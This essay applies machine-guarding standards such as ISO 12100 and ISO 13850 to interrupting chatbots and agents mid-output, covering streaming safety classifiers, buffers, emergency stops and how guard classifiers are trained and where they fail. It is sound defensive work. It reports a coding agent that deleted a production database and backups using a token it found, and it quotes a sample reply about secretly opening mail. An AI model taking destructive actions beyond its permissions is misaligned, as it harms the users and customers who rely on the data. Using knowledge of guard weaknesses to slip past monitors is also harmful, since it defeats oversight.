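# What machine guarding standards imply for interrupting generative models mid-output

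## How machines are made safe and how generative models produce output

Machine guarding is the part of safety engineering that keeps people away from a machine's dangerous parts, or stops those parts before a person can reach them. International standards specify when a machine needs a barrier, how far from the danger a sensor must sit, how the machine must stop, and what a designer may not use the red emergency button for. Generative models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text in response to a request, and they sometimes need stopping partway too. A reply may turn into instructions for hurting someone, or a model that operates other software may start deleting the wrong files.

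Machine guarding standards do not legally apply to chatbots, so anything they imply about chatbots is an argument by analogy. That argument depends on describing accurately what a guarded machine consists of and what happens in and around a model while it generates a reply.

### A guarded press

A power press drives a heavy ram down onto a die to cut or bend sheet metal. An operator stands in front and feeds in the blanks by hand. Bolted steel panels close off the sides and back, and a hinged door gives fitters access when they change the die. A light curtain, which is a row of invisible beams between two posts, runs across the open front where the operator's hands go in. The control panel has a large red button.

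The vocabulary used here comes from *Safety of machinery* (2010), also known as ISO 12100, a standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and harm means "physical injury or damage to health". The closing ram is a permanent hazard, present whenever the press is working. Other hazards appear unexpectedly, as when a part breaks and flies off. The hazard zone is any space in or around the machine "in which a person can be exposed to a hazard". On the press, this is mainly the gap between ram and die, but it also includes anywhere the pieces of a shattered tool could land. A hazard injures someone only if a person is exposed to it, but under ISO 12100 designers must assume that an unprotected hazard will sooner or later lead to harm. They therefore can't justify leaving the gap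 open because no one has been hurt so far.

The steel panels are fixed guards. A guard is a "physical barrier, designed as part of the machine to provide protection", and a fixed guard can be removed only with tools or by breaking its fastenings. The door is also a guard, but people have to open it regularly, so it has an interlock, a device that prevents dangerous machine functions from operating under set conditions, generally while a guard is open. The door, interlock and control system together form an interlocking guard. The ram cannot run until the door is shut, and if someone opens the door while the ram is moving, the control system gets a stop command. Shutting the door again allows the press to run but does not start it, which protects anyone who still has an arm inside. Some interlocking guards also have a lock that keeps the door shut until the danger has passed, which is useful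 when the moving parts take a while to stop.

A light curtain on a press detects a hand but does not block it, so ISO classes it as a protective device, defined as a "safeguard other than a guard". When a hand interrupts a beam, the curtain signals the control system, which stops the ram. If the ram takes too long to stop, or the curtain is too close to the die, the hand can reach the die while the ram is still moving. A panel bolted over the gap would not depend on timing, but it would prevent the operator from feeding the press.

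The stop that the curtain triggers is a safety function, meaning one "whose failure can result in an immediate increase of the risk(s)". If it fails, the next person who reaches in carelessly may lose a hand. The counter that tallies finished parts is not a safety function, because its failure affects only the records. Designers grade safety functions by how reliably they must work, and put more effort into those that must be more reliable.

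An emergency stop is a function, triggered by a single human action, that is intended to "avert arising or reduce existing hazards to persons", or to limit damage to the machine or the work in it. A separate standard, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), distinguishes the emergency stop device from the emergency stop function. The device is the red button, and the function includes everything that happens after someone presses it, until the ram has stopped. If the wire behind the button is broken, the device is still there but the function is lost. ISO also classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, which designers may not substitute for safeguards, because somebody has to notice the danger and press the button. When a hand is under a press's falling ram, there is no time to do either.

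A few more terms belong with the button:

- **Span of control** is the part of the machinery that a given emergency stop halts. On a line of six presses, one button might stop all six or only the nearest.
- **Stop categories** are the three ways of stopping: cut the power at once, stop under control and then cut it, or stop under control and keep it on.
- **Safe state** is the condition in which the stop must leave the machine so that stopping does no harm of its own. A press whose raised ram drops when the power goes off does not have one.
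- **Reset** is the deliberate human act that ends the stop command. It permits a restart and must not cause one.

### The family of standards

Machine safety standards form three tiers. The standards named here share the main title *Safety of machinery*, so people usually refer to them by number. The type A standard, ISO 12100, covers basic concepts for all machinery. Each type B standard covers one aspect of safety, or one type of safeguard, across many kinds of machine. ISO 13850 covers emergency stops. ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), covers how far a light curtain or similar device must be from the hazard zone so that the dangerous motion stops before a person reaches it. ISO 14119, *Safety of machinery* (2024), covers interlocks and how to discourage people from defeating them. Two other type B standards cover the reliability of the control systems behind the safeguards. ISO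 13849-1 applies to any technology and includes software design, according to *A new edition of EN ISO 13849-1:2023* (2023), an announcement from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 62061, *Safety of machinery* (2026), covers similar ground for machines that are not carried by hand while working. Type C standards give detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines, and they take precedence where they differ from a type A or type B standard.

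A new edition of ISO 12100 is overdue. ISO's members rejected a first draft and then, in late 2025, a second. Voting on a third closed on 15 September 2026, and a week later Certifico (2026), an Italian publisher that tracks safety rules, recorded that the revision was still in its enquiry phase. One disagreement is over the term "tolerable risk". International practice uses it widely, but the European Union's new Machinery Regulation refers to "residual risk" instead, and CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* lists the mismatch among several issues that the drafters had not settled. The definitions here therefore come from the 2010 edition, though their wording is being revised. In the third draft, which Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) reproduces in part, opening an interlocking guard produces a command to bring the machine "to a safe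 state", whereas in the 2010 edition it produces a stop command. The draft also limits the emergency stop to hazards to people and mentions damage to machinery or work in progress only in a note.

### How a model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are fragments of text such as short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. In symbols, the program draws token *x*ₜ from the distribution *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), where the earlier tokens include the user's request and the reply so far. The loop ends when the model produces an end-of-reply marker or the program reaches a length limit.

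The program regains control after every token, so it can stop the model by not requesting another. No moving part, such as a ram, has to lose momentum first. Ordinary generation does not revise earlier tokens; it can only add more, such as an apology. The full reply also can't be inspected while the first words appear, because the rest has not been generated yet. At the fortieth token, a harmless answer and a dangerous one may still be word for word the same.

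Some services wait for the whole reply before showing any of it. If a model generates 50 tokens a second, a 600-token reply leaves the reader looking at an empty screen for twelve seconds. Most chat services avoid this wait by streaming, which means sending tokens as the model generates them, singly or in small batches. The first words appear almost at once, and the reader may still be on the second sentence while the model is generating the tenth.

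A streaming classifier is a model that scores a reply for harm while the reply is still being generated. When the score crosses a threshold, the surrounding program ends the generation loop. If tokens go straight to the reader while the classifier scores them in parallel, the reader has already received part of the harmful passage when generation stops. The service can instead keep the newest tokens in a hold-back buffer until the classifier has scored them. The text then reaches the reader slightly later, but all of it has been scored.

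These two designs differ in their release points, the moments when text reaches the reader and a stop can no longer take it back. An app can remove a paragraph from the screen, but the reader may already have read or copied it. A reply that arrives all at once has one release point, while a streamed reply has one for every batch of tokens, possibly hundreds in a minute. A stop protects the reader only from the batches that have not yet gone out.

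Release works differently when the model operates other software. The usual arrangement is an agent, in which ordinary software, called the agent program, runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as functions for sending email or querying a database. The model generates text in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in the details, such as an email's address, subject line and message. The program picks out that text, makes the call with credentials it holds, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. A task may take many such rounds.

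In this arrangement the model produces only text, and the agent program carries out the actions. The release point is the moment a tool call reaches an outside system. Just before it, there is a natural pause when the request is complete but the program has not yet carried it out. A check there often keeps no one waiting, because nobody is reading the output as it streams. Stopping an action is harder after the release point. An email is sent in an instant, but a bank transfer or a bulk deletion may take minutes or longer. During that time the action is in flight, meaning that the agent has started it and the outside system has not finished. Halting the model has no effect on an in-flight action. A person or another program has to cancel it where it is running, if that is possible.

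### Outside the definition of a machine

ISO defines machinery as an assembly, with a drive system or meant to have one, of "linked parts or components, at least one of which moves". A chatbot has no such part. The cooling fans in the data centre move, but they don't put the reader at risk. The third draft of the new edition keeps the moving part in the definition, although its scope now includes artificial intelligence. That scope is meant for AI inside machinery, such as a robot arm whose control software learned from data. A technical report that CEN (2022), the European Committee for Standardization, adopted from ISO takes the same approach to machine learning in machines, and it excludes AI that does the safety work itself, for example in a safety-related sensor. A streaming classifier does that kind of work, so the report would give no guidance on it even if a chatbot counted as a machine.

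The definition of harm is a further obstacle because it covers only physical injury and damage to health, and ISO 12100 expressly excludes damage to property. The definition could therefore cover a reply that encourages a reader to injure himself, but not an agent that empties his bank account. A note in the third draft, in the copy that Certifico published, says the risk assessment process "can be equally effective in assessing other types of risks", including damage to property. This suggests that the method could be useful beyond physical injury, but the note is only in a draft and concerns risk assessment rather than the choice of safeguards.

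The comparison is useful because both fields need to stop a running process before it harms someone. In both, designers can choose a barrier that lets nothing through, a detector that must trigger a stop in time, or a person with a stop button. Machine designers have had to write down what each of these can be relied on to do, and most of their terms apply to generative models with little change.

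| Machinery term | Counterpart for a generative model |
|---|---|
| Hazard zone | The people, accounts and systems that the output can reach |
| Guard | A check that output must pass before release |
| Protective device | A streaming classifier that triggers a stop |
| Safety function | Any function whose failure raises the risk at once, such as the stop that the classifier triggers |
| Emergency stop | One human action that halts a model or agent, in addition to the other safeguards |
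| Span of control | The agents, sessions or tools that one stop command halts |
| Safe state | A condition in which the stop itself does no harm, for example with no half-finished change left in a database |
| Reset | A person's decision to lift the halt, separate from the command that sets the agent running again |

A person at a press moves towards the hazard, whereas a generative model's output moves towards the person. The distances in ISO 13855 are therefore based on how fast people walk and reach. A closer workshop comparison may be the screen that catches flying fragments, but ISO 13855 does not cover ejected material. A designer who applies the standard's reasoning about time and distance to a model has to measure how fast the text travels to the reader.

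## Deciding whether an interruption is the right safeguard

ISO 12100 requires designers to assess a machine's risks before they choose a stop button or any other protective measure. They set the limits within which people will use the machine, identify its hazards, estimate the risk from each one and evaluate whether that risk needs reducing. They then choose measures in a fixed order of preference, in which a stop does not come first. The same procedure can help someone decide whether interrupting a generative model is the right response to a risk or whether to try another measure first.

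The 2010 edition contains this procedure, but the more detailed wording below comes from the rejected second draft of its replacement, which ISO circulated in October 2025. The procedure has changed little. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells risk assessment software, describes the third draft as essentially an editorial revision that keeps the 2010 diagram of the risk reduction steps.

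Three deployments will serve as examples. The first is a public chatbot that answers questions on any subject and might give dangerous technical instructions. The second is a chatbot talking to a person who is considering suicide. The third is a coding agent with write access to a production database that a company's customers depend on.

### Limits and hazards

The limits of a machine include its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO defines as use that the designer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". Designers also have to consider who will be near the machine, from trained operators to visitors and children who know nothing about it.

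For a public chatbot, that means more or less anyone. A provider can easily predict that a student will ask about a chemical reaction and then try it in the kitchen, and that people in distress will confide in a chatbot sold as a homework helper. Crisis conversations are therefore also within the public chatbot's limits, whether or not the provider planned for them. A developer under deadline may well point the coding agent at the live system because the test copy is out of date. ISO lists both taking the "path of least resistance" and pressure to keep the machine running among the behaviour designers should expect.

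The draft excludes illegal misuse from the risk assessment, though designers must still consider cyber threats that could affect safety. A chatbot provider can't make the same exclusion, because people who deliberately seek dangerous instructions are a main reason for having safeguards.

Next, designers identify hazards in every task and every state of the machine, including normal operation. A model can produce a harmful reply even when its hardware and software work as built, so looking only for faults would miss most of its hazards.

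| Deployment | Hazard | Hazard zone | Release point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Instructions that enable serious injury | The reader and anyone the reader could hurt by following them | Each batch of text, as it reaches the reader |
| Chatbot with a person in crisis | Text that encourages self-harm, or a reply that breaks off when the person needs an answer | The person in the conversation | Each batch of text, as it reaches the person |
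| Coding agent | A command that deletes or corrupts live data | The database, any backups that the agent's credentials reach, and the customers who rely on the records | The moment a command reaches the database |

Fragments from a broken die land within a limited distance of the press, but instructions can travel much further because a reader can copy them and send them on. The coding agent's credentials set the boundary of its hazard zone, but the developer may not know everything those credentials give it access to.

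### Estimating and evaluating the risk

Risk combines the severity of harm with its probability. ISO breaks probability down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that could cause harm, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting that harm. The draft gives no single formula for combining these elements. It states that many assessments can only be qualitative and advises designers to focus on reducing risk rather than estimating it very precisely.

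Designers must consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even if it is unlikely. This requirement affects the public chatbot most. If one reply in ten million contained usable instructions for killing people, a service sending a hundred million replies a day would send ten such replies daily. Most would probably lead to no harm, but the provider could not dismiss the risk because the rate is low or because no harm has occurred so far.

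The possibility of avoiding harm differs between the deployments. The student with the chemistry question has some time between reading and acting, and may check the instructions elsewhere. A person in crisis may be exhausted, alone and less able to question what he reads. Designers have to allow for stress, fatigue and accumulated exposure, because a conversation might be dangerous over several weeks even if no single reply looks alarming. Harm to the database comes suddenly, and the chance of limiting it depends largely on whether a backup survives.

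After estimating the risk, designers evaluate whether they need to reduce it. They repeat the evaluation after each step of risk reduction and check whether the new measure has introduced another hazard. An interruption can fail this check. Cutting off a reply to a person in crisis may spare them a harmful sentence, but it may also leave them with half a sentence and no further response.

### Reducing the risk, in order

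ISO requires designers to reduce risk in three steps:

1. **Inherently safe design** removes a hazard or makes it less dangerous by changing the machine itself, without guards or protective devices.
2. **Safeguarding** adds guards and protective devices where design cannot reasonably do enough. Complementary measures such as emergency stops belong to this step as well.
3. **Information for use** warns people about the risk that remains and tells them how to work safely.

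The measures come in this order because one built into the machine is likely to keep working, whereas experience has shown that even good safeguards can fail and that people sometimes bypass them or do not follow instructions. ISO gave the same explanation in 2003, in one of the documents that the 2010 edition replaced. If a designer makes a gap too narrow for a finger, there is no sensor to break and nothing for an operator to switch off. A light curtain across a wider gap protects the operator only if the sensor, the control system and the brake all work, and a warning sign helps only if people read and obey it.

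Design is also the only step that can eliminate a hazard, and the draft forbids designers to use information as a substitute for the other two steps. France objected in April 2026 that a diagram in the second draft lets designers bypass the order of the three steps once they judge a risk "tolerable". Manufacturers might then accept risks that they could have reduced, according to the slides *ISO 12100 Revision* (IBF Solutions, 2026). IBF Solutions reported that the third draft kept the diagram unchanged. A provider that decided its chatbot was safe enough before considering any change to its design would be making the mistake that France described.

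#### The coding agent

For the coding agent, inherently safe design means withholding the write credential. The agent can work on a copy of the database and produce a script, which a person reviews and runs on the live system. Because the agent cannot delete live records itself, no one needs to stop it from doing so.

Some tasks require the agent to write to the live database. The designer can still limit the credential to the tables the task needs, leave out permission to delete, and store backups where the credential gives no access. These changes reduce the severity of the worst outcome, so they also count as inherently safe design. The next step is safeguarding, such as a check in the agent program that holds every destructive command until a person approves it. Information for use would tell developers which systems the agent can reach. An instruction telling the model not to delete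 anything is arguably no stronger than information for use, because it works only if the model follows it.

An incident in April 2026 shows why the credential matters. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups in a single call to Railway, the startup's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

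The agent had run into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, it used a token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this. The Verge advised some caution about the details because part of the account came from the chatbot. It also reported that the company eventually got its data back.

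Crane put more of the blame on the surrounding systems than on the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), Railway's interface asked for no confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and the token worked across environments. Better design could have fixed each of these before anyone considered interrupting the agent. The case also shows that to withhold a credential, a developer has to leave it out of the agent's settings and make sure that no token with the same power is stored anywhere the agent can read.

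#### The two chatbots

Inherently safe design is harder for a public chatbot. A bank can limit its support assistant to questions about accounts, which removes most dangerous subjects with little loss of usefulness. A general chatbot has to answer chemistry students, and much of what they need to know would also help a poisoner. The developer can leave the most hazardous material out of the training data, but the model may still infer some of it from the rest.

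Most developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This fits ISO's definition of inherently safe design, because it changes how the system operates without adding a guard. It fits the reason for ranking design first much less well, because a trained refusal is only a tendency, and a model may refuse one request and comply with another that means the same thing. A designer should therefore not rely on it as a machine builder relies on a narrow gap, which stays narrow, and will still need a safeguard that checks the output before release. Warnings come last, and may help a careless hobbyist but not stop someone who wants to cause injury.

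In the crisis conversation, the designer can change what the service does, for example by passing the person to a trained human early or avoiding features that encourage him to rely on the chatbot for company night after night. The safeguard is a check that holds back a harmful passage and replaces it with a suitable reply and a way to reach a person who can help. A notice that the chatbot is not a crisis service is information for use, and it is a weak measure here because the person may be in no state to look for it or act on it.

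### Where a detector needs a barrier

Safeguarding includes both guards and detectors, so a designer who has reached this step still has to choose between them. In the 2025 draft, ISO lists features of a machine that can rule out relying on sensing devices alone:

- The machine tends to eject materials or parts.
- It produces emissions, such as noise, radiation or dust.
- Its stopping time is erratic or excessive.
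- It cannot stop part-way through a cycle.

If the die shatters, a light curtain won't protect someone standing in front of the press, because stopping the ram doesn't stop steel that is already in the air. A screen would catch it. ISO gives guards two main functions, which are to keep people away from the danger and to contain what the machine throws out.

American rules follow similar reasoning. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) usually prefers guards because they are physical barriers, according to its guide *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations*. The guide restricts presence-sensing devices, such as light curtains, to machines that stop before the operator can reach the danger. A press with a full-revolution clutch cannot do this because it completes its stroke once someone has tripped it, as SafetyNow's training page *Machine Guarding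 the Full Rev Press* explains. OSHA's federal rule, *Mechanical power presses*, therefore bans presence-sensing devices on these machines.

Streamed text resembles material ejected from a machine, because a stop cannot take back a batch that has already reached the reader. If the text that triggers a streaming classifier could itself do harm, the service also needs something that works like the screen that catches ejected material. A hold-back buffer can do this, but the service then has to decide how much text to hold.

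This argument has two weaknesses. First, ISO's list covers devices that detect people, but a streaming classifier detects the hazard itself, so the list does not strictly apply to it. The reason for the entry on ejected material still holds, because in both cases the stop acts on the source after the danger has left it. Second, ISO writes that the listed features "can preclude the sole use" of sensing devices, which is weaker than a ban and would still allow a detector that works together with a barrier.

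A more serious difficulty is that a steel screen catches a fragment whether or not anyone has recognised it as dangerous, while a check on text usually depends on a classifier and lets through dangerous text that the classifier misjudges. Holding text back gives the classifier time to act but does not make it more accurate. Some checks on agents work more like the screen. For example, an agent program can reject every delete command addressed to the live database without assessing whether a particular deletion is sensible.

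The other entries on ISO's list apply unevenly. Emissions loosely correspond to the crisis conversation, where harm may build up over many replies that each seem mild. Stopping time is less of a problem for chatbots than for presses because the program can end generation after any token, although the time a classifier needs to recognise a harmful reply can vary a good deal. The inability to stop part-way through a cycle matters most for agents. Like the stroke of a full-revolution press, a delete command may be impossible to stop once it has started. A detector that reacts after the command has been sent is then no better than a light curtain on that press, so the check has to happen before the agent program sends the command.

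### How much text it takes to do harm

A single sentence from a dangerous procedure often can't cause harm on its own, as a steel fragment can. Suppose a procedure has twelve steps and doesn't work without the last four. If the classifier triggers during step five and step six reaches the reader before the stop takes effect, the reader has only the first six steps, which don't work on their own. In this case a detector is enough without a barrier, and the comparison with ejected material overstates the danger.

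A stop may be enough if it takes effect before the smallest piece of output that can do harm can get out. Otherwise, the designer needs a barrier.

In the crisis conversation, the smallest piece may be a single sentence, such as one telling the person his family would be better off without him. For the coding agent, it is a single command. The argument for a barrier is strong in both cases.

The public chatbot is harder to judge because the answer depends on the reader. A beginner may need all twelve steps, while someone with training may need only one temperature or ingredient, which could appear in the first sentence. Readers can also ask again and collect the parts from several replies. An incomplete procedure is sometimes more dangerous than a complete one. For example, a reply could be cut off after it tells the reader to mix two substances but before it gives the precaution of doing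 so outdoors.

A provider seldom knows how much a reader already knows, but ISO's rule about considering the most severe realistic harm suggests a way to decide. If a missing detail could help someone kill many people, the provider should assume that some reader lacks only that detail and hold the text back. If the worst likely outcome is a minor burn, a stop without a barrier may be reasonable, and it spares readers the delay. Delay also affects safety, because people have a reason to remove a guard that gets in the way of their work.

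The same example shows a limit of barriers. If each of the twelve steps looks harmless alone, a check that reads one sentence at a time will pass all twelve. The classifier has to score new text together with the reply so far, and ideally with the earlier conversation.

### Whether to add an emergency stop

An emergency stop can only add to these measures, and OSHA does not consider it machine safeguarding at all.

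The 2025 draft contains a test for deciding whether a machine should have an emergency stop. The stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional hazards. If that is not possible, or if the risk cannot be reduced, ISO tells designers to question whether an emergency stop is "the best solution". Designers may still include one, but they need a better reason than that it might be useful someday.

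The button fails the test for a single dangerous reply from the public chatbot, because the reader may want the instructions and the provider's staff cannot watch every conversation as it happens. The case for the button is stronger when the whole service goes wrong, for instance after an update disables a classifier. Staff might notice within minutes, and halting the service would then prevent many further harmful replies. It would also cut off everyone using the chatbot for something harmless, including people in crisis, so the provider would have to prepare a message for them before it could say that the stop added no hazard.

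In the crisis conversation, a button that only ends the reply is hard to justify. The person may not recognise how the text is affecting him, and a supervisor who presses the button leaves him without an answer. A control that brings a trained person into the conversation would reduce the risk more.

For the coding agent, whether an interruption is the right safeguard depends on the action. Nobody at PocketOS could realistically have read the delete command, understood it and pressed a button within nine seconds, and halting Cursor after Railway had received the command would probably not have saved the data. An emergency stop is more useful when an agent is working through ten thousand customer records one at a time. If a developer notices the mistake at record forty, the stop can protect the remaining 9,960, provided it does not leave record forty half changed.

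## Detecting harmful output while it is being written

A light curtain on a press detects a simple event, because a hand in the gap is in danger whatever the operator does next. A streaming classifier has to score the part of a reply that the model has generated so far, and the next sentence may change what that part means.

A reply can become harmful partway through, or begin with a harmful statement and then correct it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a reply that begins by calling poaching illegal and damaging to local communities, then continues with "However" and offers a step-by-step guide for anyone determined to do it anyway. Nothing in the opening needs stopping. In the opposite case, a chatbot might write to a person in crisis, "You may feel that your family would be better off without you. That is the depression talking, and it is wrong."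 A classifier that stopped this reply after the first sentence would leave the person with the harmful statement and no correction.

*FreoStream* (2026), a paper on streaming guards, attributes two common faults to judging replies before they are complete. The guards block sensitive but harmless replies, and they become less reliable against deliberate attempts to evade them. Waiting for more text helps with both, but by then the reader may already have the harmful part.

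### How often to check

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a checking schedule for a reply of *T* tokens as a list of positions (γ₁, γ₂, …, γₙ) with 1 ≤ γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γₙ ≤ *T*. At each position the classifier takes the user's request and everything generated so far, and estimates the probability that the text is unsafe. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the service blocks or revises the reply. Checking every token gives the schedule (1, 2, …, *T*), and checking only the finished reply gives (*T*). A sentence-level schedule has a position at the end of each sentence.

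The "sentences" in this work are short because the program splits text at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. In the timing tests, the average reply had 160 tokens in 16 chunks of about ten tokens each.

More checks mean more chances of a false alarm. If each check on a harmless reply had the same independent chance *p* of raising a false alarm, the chance of wrongly stopping the reply during *n* checks would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last column below uses *p* = 0.001.

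| Schedule | Checks on a 160-token reply | Wait from a harmful token to the next check | Harmless replies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 160 | None | 14.8% |
| Every chunk | 16 | Up to about 10 tokens | 1.6% |
| Whole reply | 1 | Up to 159 tokens | 0.1% |

In practice, neighbouring prefixes are nearly identical, so their scores are not independent and the true difference is smaller than this. But *p* is unlikely to be the same for all three schedules, because a classifier has less information after half a clause than after the whole reply.

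How much the extra checks slow a reply depends on how the classifier works. Yu and colleagues use a language model that writes out a verdict, which takes 36 milliseconds on average. Pausing generation for all 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds to a reply. Instead, they hold each new chunk in a buffer and check it while the main model generates the next one. In simulated replays, this added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, and roughly 100 milliseconds at 320.

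Token-level classifiers can be quicker still, because they keep their intermediate results and don't reprocess the whole reply at every step. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka et al., 2026) reports between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the streaming guards it tested, which is less time than an eight-billion-parameter model took to generate one token. Repeatedly running an ordinary whole-reply classifier on a growing text takes far more compute. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2025) simulated this with a check every 32 tokens and found that the compute required rose steeply as replies got longer. With token-level classifiers, compute is therefore a weak objection to checking every token, and false alarms are a stronger one.

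For this reason designers rarely let a single token end a reply. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight guards from Alibaba's Qwen team, flags a reply only when two tokens in a row score as unsafe or controversial. Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor counts harmful tokens and stops the reply when the count reaches a preset total. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a moving average, so a high score on one word has little effect.

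An agent's tool calls are easier to schedule, because the agent program can check each complete call before carrying it out.

### One reply, four detectors

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to read a neighbour's letters in secret, and the model generates this reply:

> Opening a neighbour's post is illegal. However, if you are determined, steam the envelope until the flap lifts. Then reseal it with glue.

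Suppose, for simplicity, that each word is one token. A token-level classifier might give "illegal" a high score because the word often appears in harmful conversations. It might then give the next few words low scores, and high scores from "envelope" onwards, because that word makes clear what the reader is supposed to steam.

| Detector | Fires after | Words generated by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, stopping at the first high score | "illegal" | 6 |
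| Every token, needing two high scores in a row | "until" | 15 |
| Every chunk, with cuts at commas | "lifts" | 18 |
| Whole reply | "glue" | 23 |

The first detector prevents the harm only by luck, because it fires on the sentence that warns the reader against the harmful act. It would also have fired if the reply had gone on to suggest talking to the neighbour.

The second fires three words before the chunk-level detector, but that doesn't necessarily protect the reader better. If the service sends each word as soon as the model generates it, the reader already has "steam the envelope until", which is most of the method. A service that holds each chunk until the classifier has passed it would show nothing after "determined", even though its detector fired later. A service with a token-level detector can also hold words back in a buffer, and what the reader sees then depends on both the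 detector and the buffer's size.

Counting harmful tokens has its own weakness, because the count never goes down. The stray score on "illegal" would still be included a thousand words later. If a classifier wrongly marked one harmless word in 200, an 800-word reply would collect four false marks on average, the total at which the Streaming Content Monitor stopped replies in its main tests.

### Labels for unfinished text

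To train a token-level classifier, developers need to know where in a reply the harm begins. Most public datasets label only the reply as a whole (Wei, Yang and colleagues, *ADTGuard*, 2026). The simplest remedy is to copy the reply's label to every token, but then words such as "I" and "The" count as harmful whenever they open a harmful reply.

Cunningham and colleagues explain that when two replies share the same opening and only one later turns harmful, the opening is labelled 1 in that reply and 0 in the other. Ordinary training therefore pushes the score of a harmless opening towards 0.5.

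Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers relied on whole-reply labels. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an output classifier to estimate, from each prefix, the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. At the start of training, they compared each token's score with the whole-reply label. They then shifted gradually to comparing the highest score so far, because the service stops a reply for good once any score crosses the threshold.

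Cunningham and colleagues kept the whole-reply labels but changed how much each token counts in training. If *z*ₜ is the smoothed score at token *t*, with positive values meaning harmful, the weight of that token is

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/τ),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the reply and τ sets how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. A harmless opening with a low score has almost no weight, so the classifier incurs no real penalty for passing it, even in a reply that later turns harmful. A confident high score in a harmless reply has a large weight and incurs a heavy penalty. This suits a system in which one false alarm ends the reply.

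#### Marking the harmful words

Li and colleagues labelled individual words instead. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies, and roughly 12,800 of the replies are harmful. A language model first labelled each sentence. In the harmful sentences, a program then marked content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, but not function words such as prepositions. Only about a third of the words in the harmful replies were labelled harmful. The method is crude, since it marks every noun in a harmful sentence, but the researchers had tried two subtler ones and found neither good enough when they checked the results by hand.

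The Streaming Content Monitor is trained on both word labels and reply labels. One part scores each token and another scores the finished reply. To make the two parts' scores more consistent, training also maximises 1 − *h* + *hm*, where *h* is the score for the whole reply and *m* is the highest token score. When *h* is close to 1, this expression is large only if at least one token also has a high score. Developers discard the whole-reply scorer after training and run only the token scorer.

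Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with seven billion parameters on whole replies and measured its macro F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful replies or flags harmless ones. It scored 92.75 on finished replies but only 78.60 on growing prefixes, where it wrongly stopped 37% of the harmless replies. A Streaming Content Monitor of the same size scored 97.45. At 1.5 billion parameters, the whole-reply classifier scored slightly higher than the monitor, 98.19 against 97.91, but only when it could read to the end. The monitor decided after seeing 18% of the reply on average, and it caught more than 80% of harmful replies within the first 30% of their tokens.

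FineHarm probably makes early detection look easier than it is. Almost all of its harmful replies answer harmful prompts, and the monitor is given the prompt. A rule based only on whether the prompt was harmful would classify about 79% of the pairs correctly. FineHarm also excludes replies whose sentence labels conflicted with the label for the whole reply, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

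#### Finding the first harmful token

For Qwen3Guard, Zhao and colleagues marked the token at which each harmful reply became harmful. They took every prefix of the reply, had several language models complete it, and ran a whole-reply classifier on the results. A prefix passed the first test if at least 85% of the completed replies were unsafe or controversial. That test alone would flag harmless text, because language models sometimes write harmful endings regardless of the prefix. A larger model therefore also had to judge the prefix unsafe based only on the text already written. The last token of the shortest prefix to pass both tests became the boundary. Tokens before it are labelled safe, and it and all later tokens carry the reply's label.

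The streaming version, which judges unfinished text, scored only about two points lower on average than the whole-reply version. Human annotators marked the earliest harmful sentence in 813 replies. In nearly 86% of them, the guard's first flag fell in that sentence. The guard was weaker on the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In 569 samples that included such reasoning, it flagged the harmful content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

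#### Letting the classifier find the turn

Wei and colleagues avoid separate token labels by using the classifier's own scores from the previous round of training. Suppose a harmful reply has four tokens, and the scores in the last round were 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The score rose by 0.6 at the third token and by 0.2 at the fourth, so these tokens account for 75% and 25% of the total rise. Adding up the shares gives a profile *c* of 0, 0, 0.75 and 1. The training target for each token is

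*q* = β + (1 − β)*c*.

At first β is 1 and every token has the target 1, which is the same as copying the label to each token. As β falls, the targets for the early tokens fall with it. At β = 0.5 the targets are 0.5, 0.5, 0.875 and 1.

The resulting guard, ADTGuard, matched or beat earlier guards on five benchmarks. But its training targets come from its own predictions, so if it initially gives the wrong word a high score, training may reinforce the mistake. Training also penalises any drop in the score from one token to the next, which amounts to assuming that a reply never becomes less risky as it goes on. That assumption is reasonable for a recipe, because the early steps stay dangerous whatever follows, but it fits the crisis reply poorly, because the second sentence of that reply changes the effect of the first.

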